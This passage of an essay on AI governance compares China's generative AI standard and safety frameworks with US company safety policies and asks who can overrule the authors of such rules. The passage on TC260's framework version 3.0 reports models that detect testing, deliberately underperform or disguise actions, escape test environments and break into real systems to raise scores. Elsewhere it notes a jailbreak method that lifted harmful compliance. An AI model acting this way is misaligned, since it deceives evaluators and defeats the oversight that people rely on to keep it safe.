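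The standard does protect people in other ways. Developers need consent to train on personal information, parents can limit their children's use, and users must be able to opt their conversations out of training in four clicks or fewer. Developers must also check models for backdoors and take extra care with services for critical infrastructure. These last two duties could help prevent a catastrophe, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model's abilities may be.

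### The warning that TC260 removed

TC260-003 once contained a warning about catastrophic risk. Under its general provisions, developers were to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. They were also to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

Bit Wise reported that this passage had disappeared from the draft national standard in May 2024. The final text does not restore it or include an equivalent.

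Removing the warning had little immediate effect, because TC260 had attached no test, threshold or reporting duty to it. A developer could have complied by saying that it was paying attention. TC260 may have thought the passage too vague for a national standard, and it discussed both loss of control and weapons four months later in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

That explains why TC260 removed a vague warning, but not why the committee failed to replace it with a precise one. The final standard has a reference appendix on assessment methods that fills about 25 pages in English translation. Since the committee could ask developers for 50 questions on separatism, it could also have asked for 50 on dangerous pathogens.

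TC260 made other changes that gave companies more room. The list of 31 risks was a normative appendix in TC260-003, making it part of the requirements, but in the final standard it is "for reference". This may change little in practice, because the 90% pass mark still depends on the list. Under TC260-003, companies were also to act against a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The final standard lets companies set those numbers.

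### Catastrophic risk in the frameworks

TC260 has written far more about catastrophe in its frameworks, which are guidance. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 of the framework contained perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models gain knowledge useful for weapons through training. TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to retrieve information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls to stop a system in an extreme situation.

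Version 3.0 draws on newer evidence. TC260 describes models that detected they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or disguised their actions to get a better result. Others escaped their test environments and broke into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that this behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. It also warns that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate task could attack a computer system without being told to, in the worst cases causing widespread damage without warning.

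These passages easily pass the first part of the test. Chinese and American families would both be safer if developers could reliably stop a model that was deceiving its testers.

Version 3.0 also contains a complaint about foreign policy. Under computing infrastructure risks, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development, and warns that they could cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. This is a real risk to Chinese companies and to hospitals that depend on their products. But it mostly concerns China's economic position, since a chip shortage does not make a model more likely to deceive its testers. China has since announced its own AI export controls, which *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, covered in October 2026.

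The state's diplomacy shows a similar mixture of interests. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that Xi repeated his call for human control of AI during his visit to Washington in September 2026, and that the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government agreed to slow AI development. China's foreign ministry had earlier dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Beijing has reasons to distrust an American company's proposal, but its support for human control has so far not extended to measures that might weaken its position in the AI race.

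### Colville against Sheehan and Singer

In summer 2025, Colville challenged a growing belief among Western researchers that China and the West mean much the same thing by AI safety. Singer had seen a "strong similarity" between the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and international thinking about catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

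Colville thought the generative AI standard was a better guide to what the pledge meant, because many of the same companies had helped write it. When a company promises to test its models for danger, it can partly mean testing them for opinions about Taiwan. He granted that some of the 31 risks matched international concerns and that dialogue on catastrophic risk was worthwhile. But he concluded that China's first priority was control for political ends, which could itself be a catastrophic risk if AI helped authoritarian governments shape public opinion.

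In an analysis published that October, Sheehan and Singer saw version 2.0's treatment of weapons, open models and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers that other countries also fear. But they too wrote that control over politically sensitive content had been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and they expected it to remain central.

The two sides therefore disagree more about which texts matter most than about what the rules contain. Colville gives more weight to the standard that companies have to meet, while Sheehan and Singer give more weight to guidance that they expect to shape later standards. The underlying question is whether the passages on catastrophe will become requirements.

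The evidence since then is mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that TC260's 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies did not explicitly address frontier risks. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans might lose control of advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, has gone further. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the academy's February 2026 update to a safety benchmark added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

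In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. That seems right. Colville gives the better account of what the state enforces, and Sheehan and Singer of what its experts increasingly worry about.

Sheehan and Singer also point out that the Party might take loss of control seriously for its own sake, since an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Many of the measures that would protect the regime from that danger, such as reliable ways to shut a model down, would also protect the public.

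The public's interests and the Party's conflict when a warning of danger embarrasses officials. Suppose a chatbot in Wuhan had told users in early January 2020 that local doctors were worried about a new virus. Police treated Li Wenliang's warning as a false rumour, and a regulator could have said the chatbot was spreading "false and harmful information" or undermining social stability, both of which are among the 31 risks. A rule meant to protect the Party could then have made the outbreak worse.

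### Tests of political censorship

Colville also tested three chatbots, GLM-4.5 from Zhipu AI, Qwen3 from Alibaba and DeepSeek-R1. The sample questions treated Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity, so he asked each chatbot, in English, whether it could recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 recommended none and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. When asked separately about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM-4.5 denied that any such process existed.

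Three models answered one question in one language, and Colville did not report asking American chatbots the same question. Chatbots can also give a different answer when a question is repeated. The results illustrate his argument, but they cannot show how common such answers were or whether the standard caused them.

A larger study, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), supports him on the first point. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and several American ones. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The model's origin mattered more than whether the questions were in Chinese or English, so Colville's use of English probably did not distort his results much. Some of the difference may come from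 training data that censors had already shaped, and some from what developers did to comply with the rules.

Restrictions on political content did not make the models safe in other ways. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, and these models are now more than a year old. But one would expect this result from a standard that has thousands of political keywords and no test of whether a model helps with weapons.

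Chinese developers may have improved since then. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

### Company rules that depend on competitors

American companies' safety frameworks contain no tests of loyalty to the management. Their self-protective clauses are harder to spot, because most of them take the form of exceptions to real safety rules. Several companies have reserved the right to apply weaker safeguards, or to discount a risk, when someone else has already created the danger:

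| Document | When the company may do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024 version | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
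| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None stated |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | People could already do the same harm without Meta's model | Meta sets its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable" |

There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If an attacker can download an unprotected model, a strict filter on ChatGPT may inconvenience doctors and vaccine researchers without stopping the attacker. A careful company that loses its customers to a careless one also loses its influence over the industry.

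The trouble is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose that a careless developer's model creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Ten other companies then relax their safeguards, and each adds only 1 in 10,000. The total is about:

0.001 + (10 × 0.0001) = 0.002

Each company added a tenth of the original risk, and together they doubled it. No company's clause limits the total risk, which is what the people at risk care about. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the four, and the requirement to stay more protective than the other developer should slow a race to the bottom. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

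The clauses also fit poorly with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed and which contain no exception for competitors' actions. A company can avoid openly breaching the commitments by defining its thresholds in terms of added risk, as Meta did.

How OpenAI treats this clause in its new framework will be one of the clearer signs of whose interests the framework serves, particularly now that several companies have models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

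### Commitments that companies have weakened

Companies have also loosened their rules shortly before they would have had to comply with them. Anthropic's policy required stronger security against the theft of any model that could significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 the company narrowed this requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that security standard. Defending against such an employee is very hard, and the original requirement may have been too ambitious, but the public learned of this problem only when Anthropic was about to have to meet the requirement.

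The larger change came in the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to *Time*, the new policy committed the company to delaying development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others continued would not help anyone.

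Kaplan could be right, since a pause by the most careful developer might leave careless developers with the most advanced models. But a company that believes it is the most careful developer will always find this argument attractive. The new condition also protects people least when the race is close, which is when every company feels most pressure to take risks.

Anthropic later gave up revenue by pausing the release of new advanced models, so weaker written rules don't always lead to less careful behaviour. But they do make the public more dependent on the company's judgement, because people can hold Anthropic to a promise more easily than to a decision it was free not to make.

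OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its other policies. It is reasonable to keep a framework focused on mass death, but a public body looking at much the same evidence made a different choice. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine four risks, including harmful manipulation.

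Vague wording, such as Google's promise to consult governments "where appropriate", gives companies more discretion. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of 75 safety documents from three AI companies, treats such wording as part of a pattern. It found that the companies spread responsibility widely among themselves, users and governments, while leaving it unclear who was accountable. It argues that the documents present companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

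A close reading of language and power cannot show what the companies intended, and some vagueness in the rules is unavoidable when nobody knows what the next model will do. A useful check is whether a company says it may remove safeguards in its framework or only add to them. The public can benefit from added safeguards, but it has to trust the company not to misuse a right to remove them.

### Separating the political rules from the safety rules

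On paper, it is fairly easy to accept China's rules on dangerous AI and reject its censorship. TC260 discusses models that deceive their testers in a different passage from the one on export controls, and nothing in the first depends on the second. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's benchmark has separate categories for frontier safety and content safety, so a foreign laboratory could use one and ignore the other.

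The generative AI standard is harder to divide, because a single pass mark covers all 31 risks. Other Chinese safety scores have the same problem. The Diplomat's *Aligning AI With China's Authoritarian Value System* describes a comparison by the Chinese company Equal Ocean in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored extremely badly on safety, apparently because it could not offer "correct guidance based on socialist core values". Someone who saw only the score might have thought the model was dangerous. A companion standard on training data also mixes the two kinds of risk. The Georgetown research centre CSET notes in its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the definition of safety covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of the Party.

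Political training may also affect a model's other behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive terms. When the researchers told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. They suggested, but had not proved, that training the model to follow Chinese rules might have taught it to associate certain words with bad behaviour. If they are right, censoring a model can make it less safe.

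Courts face a similar problem when part of a law is invalid, and they often ask whether legislators would have passed the rest without that part. In *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the US Supreme Court struck down a coal law's price rules along with its labour rules, even though Congress had written that each could remain in force without the other. Congress then passed a second coal law without the labour rules, which the Court upheld.

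By that reasoning, the Chinese standard would probably not survive without its political provisions, since political control was the main reason for China's binding AI rules. The frameworks would lose much less. The companies' documents would also survive without their exceptions for competitors, which weaken the safety rules but are not the reason those rules exist.

A government can adopt a good rule without accepting its author's authority. Kenya could require circuit breakers in AI systems because they are a good idea, whatever its officials think of TC260. California could keep SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework but amend the law so that companies could not use a competitor's carelessness to justify weaker safeguards.

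The woman in Chengdu has no such choice. The CAC approves or rejects a chatbot as a whole, so a company cannot legally offer her one that refuses to help with weapons but will tell her what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

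## Who can overrule the authors of the rules

The woman in Chengdu and a nurse in Sacramento could both complain that the rules on AI accept too large a chance of catastrophe, say 1 in 1,000 a year, and ask for a lower limit. Their complaint has force only if someone has a duty to answer it, the power to change the rules, or the power to remove whoever wrote them.

### The CAC as a Party and a state body

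For someone in Chengdu, the obvious place to complain is the CAC, which has direct authority over TC260, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023). The CAC's obligations to that person depend on whether it is a government agency or a Party office, and sources differ on that. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists it among the offices of the State Council, China's cabinet, and notes that it is the same body as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* describes it as the executive arm of that commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

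Jamie Horsley concluded in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) did not seem to be formally an administrative agency, even when it used powers that state law had given it. The CAC began in 2011 as an office within the State Council's propaganda arm, and in 2014 the State Council gave it authority over online content. In March 2018 the State Council published a bulleted list of its components. The CAC appeared without a bullet, next to a statement that it was one institution with two nameplates and belonged among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee.

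Her reading fits the evidence better than a chart that places the CAC under the State Council. The CAC lists its Party name first, and its leaders' Party posts became public before the State Council appointed them to the matching state posts.

This matters to the woman in Chengdu because China's laws on disclosure, appeals and lawsuits apply to administrative agencies. In 2022 Horsley found that the CAC published no budget, organisational chart or annual report on open government information, although most agencies do. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi $1.2 billion that year, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Its website offered two ways to complain, by reporting a breach of Party discipline or by writing to the director's mailbox.

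The CAC has since issued detailed procedures for penalties and other enforcement, which China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023) summarises. These procedures are more useful to a company facing a fine than to someone who thinks the CAC is too lenient.

The Party can remove the CAC's leaders. Lu Wei, who ran it until 2016, was sentenced in 2019 to 14 years in prison for bribery. Officials there face consequences from their superiors, but Lu's punishment had nothing to do with how much risk he had accepted on other people's behalf.

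### Courts and legislative review in China

The woman could try to sue. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) lets citizens go to court when an administrative act infringes their lawful rights, but courts may not hear a direct challenge to regulations, rules or other generally binding decisions. Someone already suing over a particular act can ask the court to examine a lower-ranking document on which the act was based. If the judges find the document unlawful, they can refuse to apply it and advise the body that issued it to change it, but they can't strike it down.

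It is unclear whether she could even sue the CAC. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central body. In 2019 a court held that its counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ that people could sue, but a year later the Shanghai counterpart defended a case, apparently without raising that objection.

A second route is "recording and review", China's system for resolving conflicts between laws and lower-ranking rules. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the State Council can annul its departments' rules. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles most legislation between the full congress's annual sessions, oversees these rules only indirectly and cannot annul them. Any citizen may ask either body for a review.

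The system does change rules. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice, which runs reviews for the State Council, found 23 faulty administrative rules that their authors then corrected. The Standing Committee received a record 6,705 requests in 2025 (Changhao 2026, *2025 Recording & Review Report*). After a challenge by citizens, Shanghai repealed a condition that denied permanent residence to migrants with any criminal record. But the cases in the report concerned local rules and court documents, and none concerned AI.

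The woman's complaint fits this system badly. Reviewers mostly ask whether a rule conflicts with a higher law, and no Chinese law sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. Her best argument might be that a rule's measures don't serve its stated purpose, which became a ground for State Council review in 2024. She could say that a rule meant to protect the public from AI is defective if it includes no test of whether AI helps with weapons. But the State Council's procedure covers regulations and rules, so it doesn't cover TC260's frameworks, which are guidance. Horsley also doubted whether the CAC's rules count as departmental rules at all. And the premier would be reluctant to annul the work of a body whose parent commission answers to Xi.

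Reviewers also check whether a document aligns with the major decisions of the Party's Central Committee, which is one of the grounds that Pekingnology's *China's top legislature set to have sweeping power* lists from the draft of a 2023 decision. If the Party leadership had accepted the risk, that ground would count against her.

The National People's Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that sets a limit. Its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) normally requires the Standing Committee to publish a draft for at least 30 days and release information about the comments it receives, which is more than the CAC must do. The law then passes if a majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it. Members occasionally resist. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law fell one vote short, though it passed six months later.

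Groups of 30 or more delegates can propose bills, but Changhao found that delegates submitted only 226 in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades. A spokesperson's preview of the Standing Committee's 2026 agenda included laws on trademarks, prisons and Antarctica but none on AI. In August, a senior foreign ministry official said China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. The legislature may yet act, but by December 2026 it had never set or changed a limit on catastrophic AI risk.

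### Third-party assessors

Chinese standards allow outsiders to check AI systems. The Straits Times reports that developers may commission third-party safety assessments, and that the standards also describe a role for outside evaluators and security researchers in testing open models. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

An assessor of this kind checks only whether a product meets the rule. She might find that a chatbot refused 97% of the questions that the generative AI standard requires it to refuse. She may think the test should also cover dangerous pathogens, but she can't add questions about them, and the developer who hired her has no reason to pay for her opinion on what it should cover.

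The same applies to the auditors that American companies are to hire under the White House Accord. Their findings may still help critics of a rule, though someone else has to act on them. For example, if a model passes every required test and then breaks into a hospital's computer systems, that is good evidence that the tests are inadequate.

### Criticism outside official channels

The most successful Chinese challenge to a national rule began when *Southern Metropolis Daily* exposed a death in custody. Sun Zhigang, a young designer whom police in Guangzhou had detained for not carrying a residence permit, died in March 2003 after being beaten in custody. Three legal scholars asked the Standing Committee to review the State Council regulations that allowed such detention. *Reining in Rogue Legislation* recounts that the State Council repealed them a month later, apparently of its own accord.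 Commentators suspected private consultations, because state bodies avoided rebuking one another in public. Two of the newspaper's managers later went to prison on corruption charges that many Chinese journalists saw as retaliation.

Chinese people have overturned decisions about risk, too. In 2007 thousands of residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to a peninsula near another city, where it had explosions in 2013 and 2015. The protesters could name a site, a date and a danger to their own homes. It is much harder to gather a crowd against a catastrophic AI model, in China or anywhere else, because the danger isn't tied to a particular neighbourhood.

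The CAC is also China's main internet censor and can order websites to delete complaints about its own rules. Independent campaigners would struggle to organise, since most groups need approval to register and many also need a government sponsor.

### Company boards, trusts and shareholders

The nurse in Sacramento can criticise OpenAI as harshly as she likes, but OpenAI doesn't have to reply. SB 53 requires the company to publish its reasons when it materially changes its framework, not to answer people who object. Several bodies could overrule its executives or Anthropic's:

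| Who | Whom they answer to | Known effect on a catastrophic-risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, including looser ones |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The terms of the trust, which the company and large shareholders can enforce | None on public record |
| OpenAI Foundation | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | None on public record, although a committee can halt releases |
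| Shareholders | Nobody | None on public record |
| State attorneys general | Voters in their own states | Secured the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases, but set no limit |
| Courts | Higher courts and the law | None on public record |
| Press | Owners and readers | None directly |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors and, over time, a majority. The trustees, who choose their own successors, are supposed to balance investors' interests against those of the people the company affects. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, as could shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Members of the public can neither choose trustees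 nor sue them, though the trust is meant to protect their interests.

Buying shares would not help a nurse much. Shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting the public interest only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's value at its flotation at $1.5 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion. The $2 million threshold is much lower, but still far more than her savings. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders because he controls about 60% of the votes.

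Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify," Kornbluh reports. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks so that investors can price them, but people who might die in a resulting accident have no similar right to be warned.

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who regulate charities, could have opposed the restructuring, and used that power to win some concessions. On safety, the company's directors must consider only its mission. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds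 would allow it.

That is the closest any elected official has come to creating a power to overrule a company's limit. Both attorneys general are elected, although Delaware's voters make up about 0.3% of Americans. But the committee has no duty to hear the nurse, and OpenAI has not reported that it has ever stopped a release.

OpenAI's directors have removed an author of the company's rules once, in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal power to remove him but lacked the support to make the decision last.

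### Attorneys general, courts and the press

State officials can also sue companies over harm to the public. On 14 October 2026, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). A victory could force OpenAI to describe its products more honestly, but consumer protection law does not limit how large a chance of a pandemic the company may accept.

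An American court could review such a limit if a federal agency had set it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge an agency's decision that added about 1 in 200,000 to a person's lifetime risk of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would fall ill. The court heard the case, though the group lost. The nurse has no equivalent decision to challenge, since no agency has set a limit on catastrophic AI risk, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Her difficulty resembles the one in Chengdu because a judge in either country would have no legal maximum to test the rule against.

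Courts become more useful after a disaster. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account months earlier because of conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The company says her activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time. Under pressure from the Canadian government, it has since pledged to change when it reports users. It now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court.

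After eight deaths, a foreign government got OpenAI to lower a safety threshold, something the company's own board had not done. The case concerns violence by one person, not catastrophic risk. Caio Machado of Harvard pointed out in the CIVICUS interview *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026) that OpenAI could change the threshold again and that no independent body could review its decisions.

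Journalists can act sooner and can make a company revise a text within days, as happened to Anthropic in October 2026 after a confidential bill it had drafted became public.

### What the federal government has done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has started the most serious federal inquiry into AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) revealed how broad it is. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi reports that it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make executives testify. The companies must respond, so this is a rare case in which someone can demand an explanation from them and impose consequences.

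Curi's source described the scope as possible violations of consumer protection law. If OpenAI promised safeguards it did not have, the FTC could call that deceptive. The FTC can also act against an "unfair" practice, which the law defines as one likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Applying this definition comes close to judging what risk is acceptable. An ambitious FTC might argue that releasing a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing mass death fails that test. By early December 2026 the agency had made no such finding, and its leaders serve a president who wants faster AI development.

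On 3 December, the White House task force announced a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. The deadline gives officials more influence over when companies check their models, but the companies still decide how much risk their controls must prevent.

Congress could take the decision away from the companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies could no longer decide for themselves how much risk to accept from the systems it covers, because those systems would be banned. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions were broad enough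 to cover existing models. If so, that is a serious fault, but legislators can amend the definitions in public, which is one reason to use a legislature.

Other proposals stop short of a ban. Kornbluh describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs are promoting another that would have government-assigned testers check models before release or wide internal use. An expert report for Governor Newsom recommended letting California order the shutdown of a dangerous model. None of these had become law by early December.

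### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wrote a bill of its own and circulated it in Congress, where TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson defending its "sensible policies". *Politico* obtained the draft and published its contents on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out how the government could block a model:

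1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and test developers' models. A developer may pay its evaluator, provided that the fee does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal court to block the model's release or use.
4. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

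No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

The draft infuriated safety advocates such as Nathan Calvin of the group Encode, who said it made him "viscerally angry". Critics thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws because it was not precise enough, but it had not promised to change the harm levels.

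In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) attacked the idea of a company writing the law that would govern it. He argued that the draft bill would legally permit models that risk killing dozens of people, and would exempt every known case of a model going rogue that summer from government intervention. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) had already answered part of this criticism, arguing that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable, just as a law on murder does not legalise assault. Neely still suspected that regulated companies tend to set thresholds they can meet.

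The word "imminent" may matter more than the number 50. A model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing 100,000 deaths has an expected yearly toll of 100, twice the draft's figure. But the chance of disaster in any given month is only about:

0.001 / 12 = 1 in 12,000

A judge could reasonably decide that this was not imminent and allow the release. The draft gives a severity but no probability. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in company safety frameworks, and here it would bind the government.

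Companies, unions and charities all send draft bills to legislators, and it is not improper for them to do so. If Congress debated Anthropic's text, amended it and passed it, the limit would have Congress's authority, whoever wrote the first draft. Who writes the draft still matters because it shapes the debate. Legislators who start with Anthropic's figures may argue about whether 50 should be 20 and never ask what chance of a million deaths is tolerable.

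### Whether an unused power counts

Defenders of company rule-making can concede all this and still say that the companies are accountable, because Americans could overrule OpenAI whenever they liked by electing a Congress that would do so. On this view, the companies set the limits because the public lets them.

The argument has support in political philosophy. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a kindly master who never interferes with a slave still dominates him, because the master could interfere at will. If an unused power can make a relationship unjust, an unused power to overrule might make one more just. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described how an unused power can affect behavior, which he called the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their conduct to what they expect a powerful person to do, so that person may never need to act.

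There are traces of this in AI. xAI adopted California's definition of catastrophe as its own threshold, and Anthropic's draft bill uses much the same figures. But the most vivid threat to companies in 2026 came from Trump, who warned them against slowing down, so a company that anticipated his reaction would have accepted more risk.

Silence is also poor evidence of consent. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to claiming that a man carried onto a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The US Supreme Court has been wary of treating Congress's failure to act as approval, because inaction usually has several equally plausible explanations. Congress is deadlocked on AI, and Austin cites polls in which most Americans want rules that they don't have.

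Congress would find the power hard to use. Trump could veto a limit, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, 34 senators could keep the companies' limits in place against the wishes of the other 66 and the entire House. Waiting for the next election is also risky. House elections come every two years, and a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 1 in 500 over that time. Voters who punish a legislator for a badly run school can have a better one later, but winning the next election wouldn't let them recover from a large enough pandemic.

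Congress's power to overrule OpenAI does not mean the public authorised OpenAI's limit, just as an owner's power to evict a squatter does not make the squatter a tenant. That power does make the limit provisional, which is worth something, because people who can challenge a limit by legal means are much better off than people who would be arrested for trying.

Defenders of the American system can say that the woman in Chengdu is in exactly this position. China's constitution lets the National People's Congress remove the president and the premier, and supporters of the party-state might point out that this is also an unused power. But the Congress has never removed a leader whom the Party wanted to keep. The woman in Chengdu could not count on the courts either, since in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, publicly denounced judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

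American voters and courts have used their powers against dangerous industries and the agencies that regulate them. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, and a court struck down one of its successor's safety rules. Kornbluh reads the elections of November 2026 as a demand for government to step in on AI. Voters had many other concerns, but the new Congress that meets in January could act on that demand. Xiamen's marchers and the scholars who took up Sun Zhigang's case also won, but only because officials chose to give way, whereas the nurse can help to replace officials who refuse her.

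The farmer in Kenya has no vote in either country. Her best hope may be her own courts, which have been willing to hear claims against foreign technology companies. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case that the son of a murdered professor and others had brought against Meta, accusing it of promoting posts that incited killings in Ethiopia.
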